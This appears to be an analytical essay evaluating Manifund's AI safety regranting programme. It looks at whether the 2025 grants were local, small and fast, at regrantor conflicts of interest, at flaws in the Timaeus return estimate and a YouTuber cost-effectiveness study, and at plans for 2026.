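The $3,000 grant from Marius Hobbhahn and Austin Chen to Florian Dietz is close to what Manifund had in mind when it argued for regranting, but the $365,000 for Forethought looks very different.

Manifund made its case for regranting in its spring 2025 announcement. Money can reach a recipient within a week if needed. One person is responsible for each decision, which should lead to more speculative grants than a committee would approve. Regrantors can also offer money to people who haven't applied, while Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF mostly wait for applications. Regrantors know things about people and projects that donors don't, and they publish their reasons for each grant, which recipients can show to future funders.

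### Local, small and fast

Manifund summed up a good regrant as "local, small & fast". A local grant is one that the regrantor finds through their own network and that Open Philanthropy doesn't already know about. Manifund told regrantors not to overthink this, because Open Philanthropy sometimes can't fund a good project for reputational reasons, or misjudges it.

"Small" refers mainly to the recipient. A group that has raised more than $1m probably has a track record and fundraising staff, so the large funders should have noticed it. Manifund was less excited by Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS, for example, than by his grants to people he mentored there. Fast grants pay for things that can't wait, such as computing, travel or the chance to hire someone exceptional. Manifund thought an organisation's yearly budget was better left to Open Philanthropy and SFF, which are slower but much richer.

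The 2025 round easily passes the size test by number of grants, with a median of $6,250, but does much worse when measured by money. Forethought and Lightcone together received $500,000, a quarter of the round's total. Forethought was already far above Manifund's $1m mark, and Neel Nanda's $200,000 grant to it was the largest regrant. Manifund's grant index records that he invited Forethought to apply, which fits the case for proactive giving. But larger funders already knew Forethought well, and an unprompted offer is most useful when nobody else would have made it.

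Funding Lightcone is easier to defend, because two of the regrantors who funded it thought the usual funders were reluctant to support it, and Manifund had allowed an exception for such cases. The $1m rule is a decent guide to whether funders have heard of a group, but a poor guide to whether they are willing to fund it.

Some of the other grants clearly went to projects close to the regrantor. In May 2026, Nanda gave $19,000 to a project that, judging by its title, supported people he was mentoring at MATS. He also thought the Asterisk blogging fellowship had slipped through a gap between funders. This mattered to him because when a project lacks funding, better-informed funders may already have turned it down for a good reason.

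Regrantors often acted together on the larger projects. Of the eight projects that received the most money, only Lyptus had a single regrantor. Manifund praises solo decisions, but Jesse Richardson, who wrote its spring 2025 review of past grants, said he would have liked a $200,000 grant to Epoch AI better if several regrantors had backed it. Chen remembered a different problem from 2023, when everyone thought Timaeus and Apollo Research were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget the money should come from.

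The published reasons vary a lot in depth. Joel Becker wrote at length about Lyptus's weaknesses, whereas Richard Ngo explained his $100,000 for Apart Research in one sentence. The index lists no reason for Mangla's $30,000 for acausal research.

### Evidence of speed

There is little dated evidence that the 2025 grants were fast. The index gives only the month of each grant, so outsiders can't tell how long a recipient waited. Some grants clearly met urgent needs. Ngo's grant to Apart dates from June 2025, the month Apart's funding was due to run out. In April 2025, Ryan Kidd gave $600 for a conference poster in Tokyo, in a grant whose title was marked "urgent".

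Other cases suggest that the grants were not always fast. Kidd paid $1,000 in November 2025 for a poster the recipient had already presented. Gavin Leech took about a month to find the money for the film on gradual disempowerment, and Lyptus had run out of funds before its largest grant arrived. Manifund could settle how fast the grants were by publishing the dates of each application, recommendation and payment.

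Fast grantmaking is also less unusual than it was. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, now takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15m, nearly all of them in 2026.

### Ties between regrantors and recipients

Local knowledge and conflicts of interest tend to come from the same relationships. Regrants with a disclosed tie to the recipient add up to at least $177,000, or 9% of the 2025 round. They include Leech's regrant for the film, Mangla's and Larsen's regrants to Lightcone, and Marcus Abramovitch's regrant to a project whose board he sat on. Disclosure lets readers give an endorsement less weight, but it doesn't add a second person's assessment of the project.

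The sharpest recent criticism of regranting comes from Nathan Young, who evaluates grants for the new funding platform Lightcone Commons. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), he reported hearing that groups of friends performed for regrantors in the FTX Future Fund's 2022 programme, and that at least one regrantor gave money to people they found attractive. He wanted stronger reporting of conflicts of interest, perhaps with prediction markets on whether an evaluator would fail to declare one.

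Chen replied that the major errors were things people failed to do. He also doubted that FTX's policy of keeping regrantors' names private had worked, and noted that Manifund publishes the names of its regrantors. Young's stories are second-hand and about another programme, but the worry applies to any regrantor. Publishing names lets people know whom to impress, but it also helps outsiders spot a suspicious grant.

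### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's main evidence of success is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. In 2023, four regrantors gave it $143,200, its first research funding. Hubinger, who had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS, gave the most. Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, whose budget had drawn the complaint about favouritism, followed his lead, and Abramovitch also contributed. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a research organisation that received $160m from Coefficient Giving.

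Manifund's *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus like a start-up and the regrantors like its early investors.

| Step | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | 20% of $160m | $32m |
| Growth since 2023 | $32m ÷ $599,700 raised that year | 53 times |
| Value of the 2023 regrants | $143,000 × 53 | $7.6m |
| All Manifund regranting to date, for comparison | – | $5.2m |

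The 20% share is Manifund's guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund chose a lower share to be cautious. At 50%, the regrants would be worth about $19m, and below 14% they would be worth less than the $5.2m.

Manifund also assumes that each year's donors buy the same fraction of the organisation. But a start-up issues new shares in every round, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes, and Manifund's calculation leaves this out. If donors bought 20% each year, the 2023 stake would have shrunk by about half by 2026, and Manifund's part would be worth $3.9m. That value would stay above $5.2m only if donors bought less than about 12% a year.

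A bigger problem is that the $160m is money for Resolution to spend, so it shows what Coefficient Giving expects from the group. Timaeus would look just as successful if the grant were a mistake.

Manifund also picked this example after the merger, from more than 300 regrants. Picking out a success is fair for hits-based giving if Manifund caused it, but Manifund's own earlier review casts some doubt on that. In 2025, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that the regrants helped it start several months sooner and with more security. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that same autumn, and Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support had played a significant role in winning it.

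So the counterfactual effect, which the 53-fold return doesn't measure, may be a few months of extra work by one good research group. That could easily be worth $143,000, and Manifund argues that months matter a great deal when AI is advancing so fast.

One reader of the Manifund post suggested that large funders should repay small funders that backed a project early. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects that others were likely to fund later.

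### Other hits and weaker grants

Manifund lists several other successes in its fundraising post for 2026. It chose them with help from Claude, which ranked past regrants by how good they looked in retrospect.

The most convincing example is one of the smallest grants. In October 2023, Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, for five weeks of research. Long would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2m and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Two other regrantors gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, and it went on to build tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inner workings of AI models.

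Apollo Research fits Manifund's rules less easily, because it had already raised $2m from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors gave it $335,000 in 2023. Manifund finds this grant less exciting than the others but still estimates a tenfold return, using the same kind of calculation as for Timaeus. Funding Forethought could likewise be a good use of money even though it is a poor fit for regranting.

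All these grants date from 2023 and 2024. Timaeus took three years to reach its merger, so it's too early to fault the 2025 round for not having a similar success.

Richardson had further doubts about two of the weaker grants in his review, to Epoch AI and SaferAI. He worried that the Epoch grant might do harm, as well as about its fit. AI companies train models on problems whose answers a computer can score, so a new test of AI systems may help make them more capable. The grant was confidential, so he couldn't tell how serious the risk was. He thought SaferAI might be growing faster than its fairly inexperienced leaders could manage. Adam Gleave, who made that grant, replied that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to gain any traction in the EU, and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

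Four regrants in the 2025 round reached $100,000, the size Chen had listed as a warning sign. Two went to Forethought and the others to Apart and Lyptus, which both badly needed money.

### An attempt to measure results

Most of this evidence consists of stories about particular grants. In September 2025, Abramovitch tried to produce numbers for one kind of work, AI safety videos. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, present the study as a first step towards a GiveWell for AI safety. Its unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

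*Views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

Abramovitch divided the total by what the videos cost, including the value of the creator's time and after subtracting income from advertising. The three weights work as follows:

- **Qa** is the quality of the audience. An average person counts as 1, and most audiences should fall between 0.1 and 100.
- **Qf** is how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1, and the normal range is 0.01 to 10.
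- **Qm** is how far the message matches the values of the person doing the sum, from −1 to 1.

Good channels came out at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that a dollar would buy ten minutes of viewing if you paid people the world's average wage to watch, or eight through YouTube advertising.

Those comparisons make the videos look better than they should, because the wage and advertising figures have no quality weights. Miles's channel had about 31.6m viewer-minutes for an estimated $1m, or 32 minutes per dollar before weighting. That is about four times the figure for advertising, and the rest of his lead comes from the weights. Using only the normal ranges for Qa and Qf, two people could give the same video scores that differ by a factor of a million.

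The study's data were also questionable. The TikTok creator whose costs Abramovitch had already criticised replied that the study had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs threefold. Using his own figures raised his score from 18 to 389. He also said he had warned Abramovitch about missing data before publication and offered to help.

Abramovitch acknowledged that he was measuring average results, while a donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar. He didn't think the study should cause large shifts in funding. Chen wanted to support more video work, and Manifund later promoted Frame, a fellowship for video creators whose first cohort ran in January 2026.

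### Why not leave it to full-time grantmakers?

One objection to regranting is that donors don't need part-time grantmakers when organisations full of specialists already exist. Manifund replies that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others can't see. It also argues that adding regrantors is easier than hiring and managing more staff, and that regranting trains people, as it did with Becker.

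The argument about the first $100,000 is plausible for grants like Long's, but Manifund has no data comparing the two groups. The evidence from the 2025 round is also mixed. Nanda, Ethan Perez and Alexandra Bates all put much of their budgets into Forethought, which the professionals had already found.

Manifund could have made a stronger argument for regranting in 2025 by pointing out that the LTFF, one of the main alternatives, had nearly stopped making grants. The LTFF used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals and new projects, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a new fund with a full-time head replaced it.

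Since then the competition has grown. SFF now has about forty people who can each approve grants quickly from their own budgets, which is much the same model as Manifund's. Those budgets total about $20m, ten times the size of the 2025 round.

### Plans for 2026

Manifund set a minimum of $2m and a target of $5m for 2026. With $2m, it first proposed giving 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start. With $5m, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, leaving about $1m, presumably for top-ups.

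Manifund later leaned towards spreading the smaller sum more widely. It listed 34 people it would like as regrantors and hoped to give each $50,000 if it raised $2m. Many had agreed, but not all. The list includes eight of the thirteen regrantors from 2025, founders of past successes such as Hoogland and Long, and five people from policy and advocacy.

The other main change is the self-funded regrantor, who gives away their own money. Manifund invited people who had at least $50,000 to donate in 2026, and offered to handle grant agreements, payments and fiscal sponsorship. These regrantors can also lend to companies or invest in them, and any returns normally go back into their Manifund accounts for more giving. The AI researcher Leo Gao tested the idea with ten grants of $10,000.

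Manifund hopes that much of the new money will come from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Chen (2026) himself raises a risk with this in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and notes that many of the field's existing donors are also heavily exposed to AI.

By 1 November 2026, donors had given about 167 projects $7.05m through Manifund that year. That figure covers the whole site, including money from donors who chose projects themselves. It also overlaps with other programmes such as the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 fund led by Abramovitch that aims to decide within about a week. Manifund doesn't seem to have published a separate total for 2026 regranting, so it is unclear whether regranting has reached even the $2m minimum.
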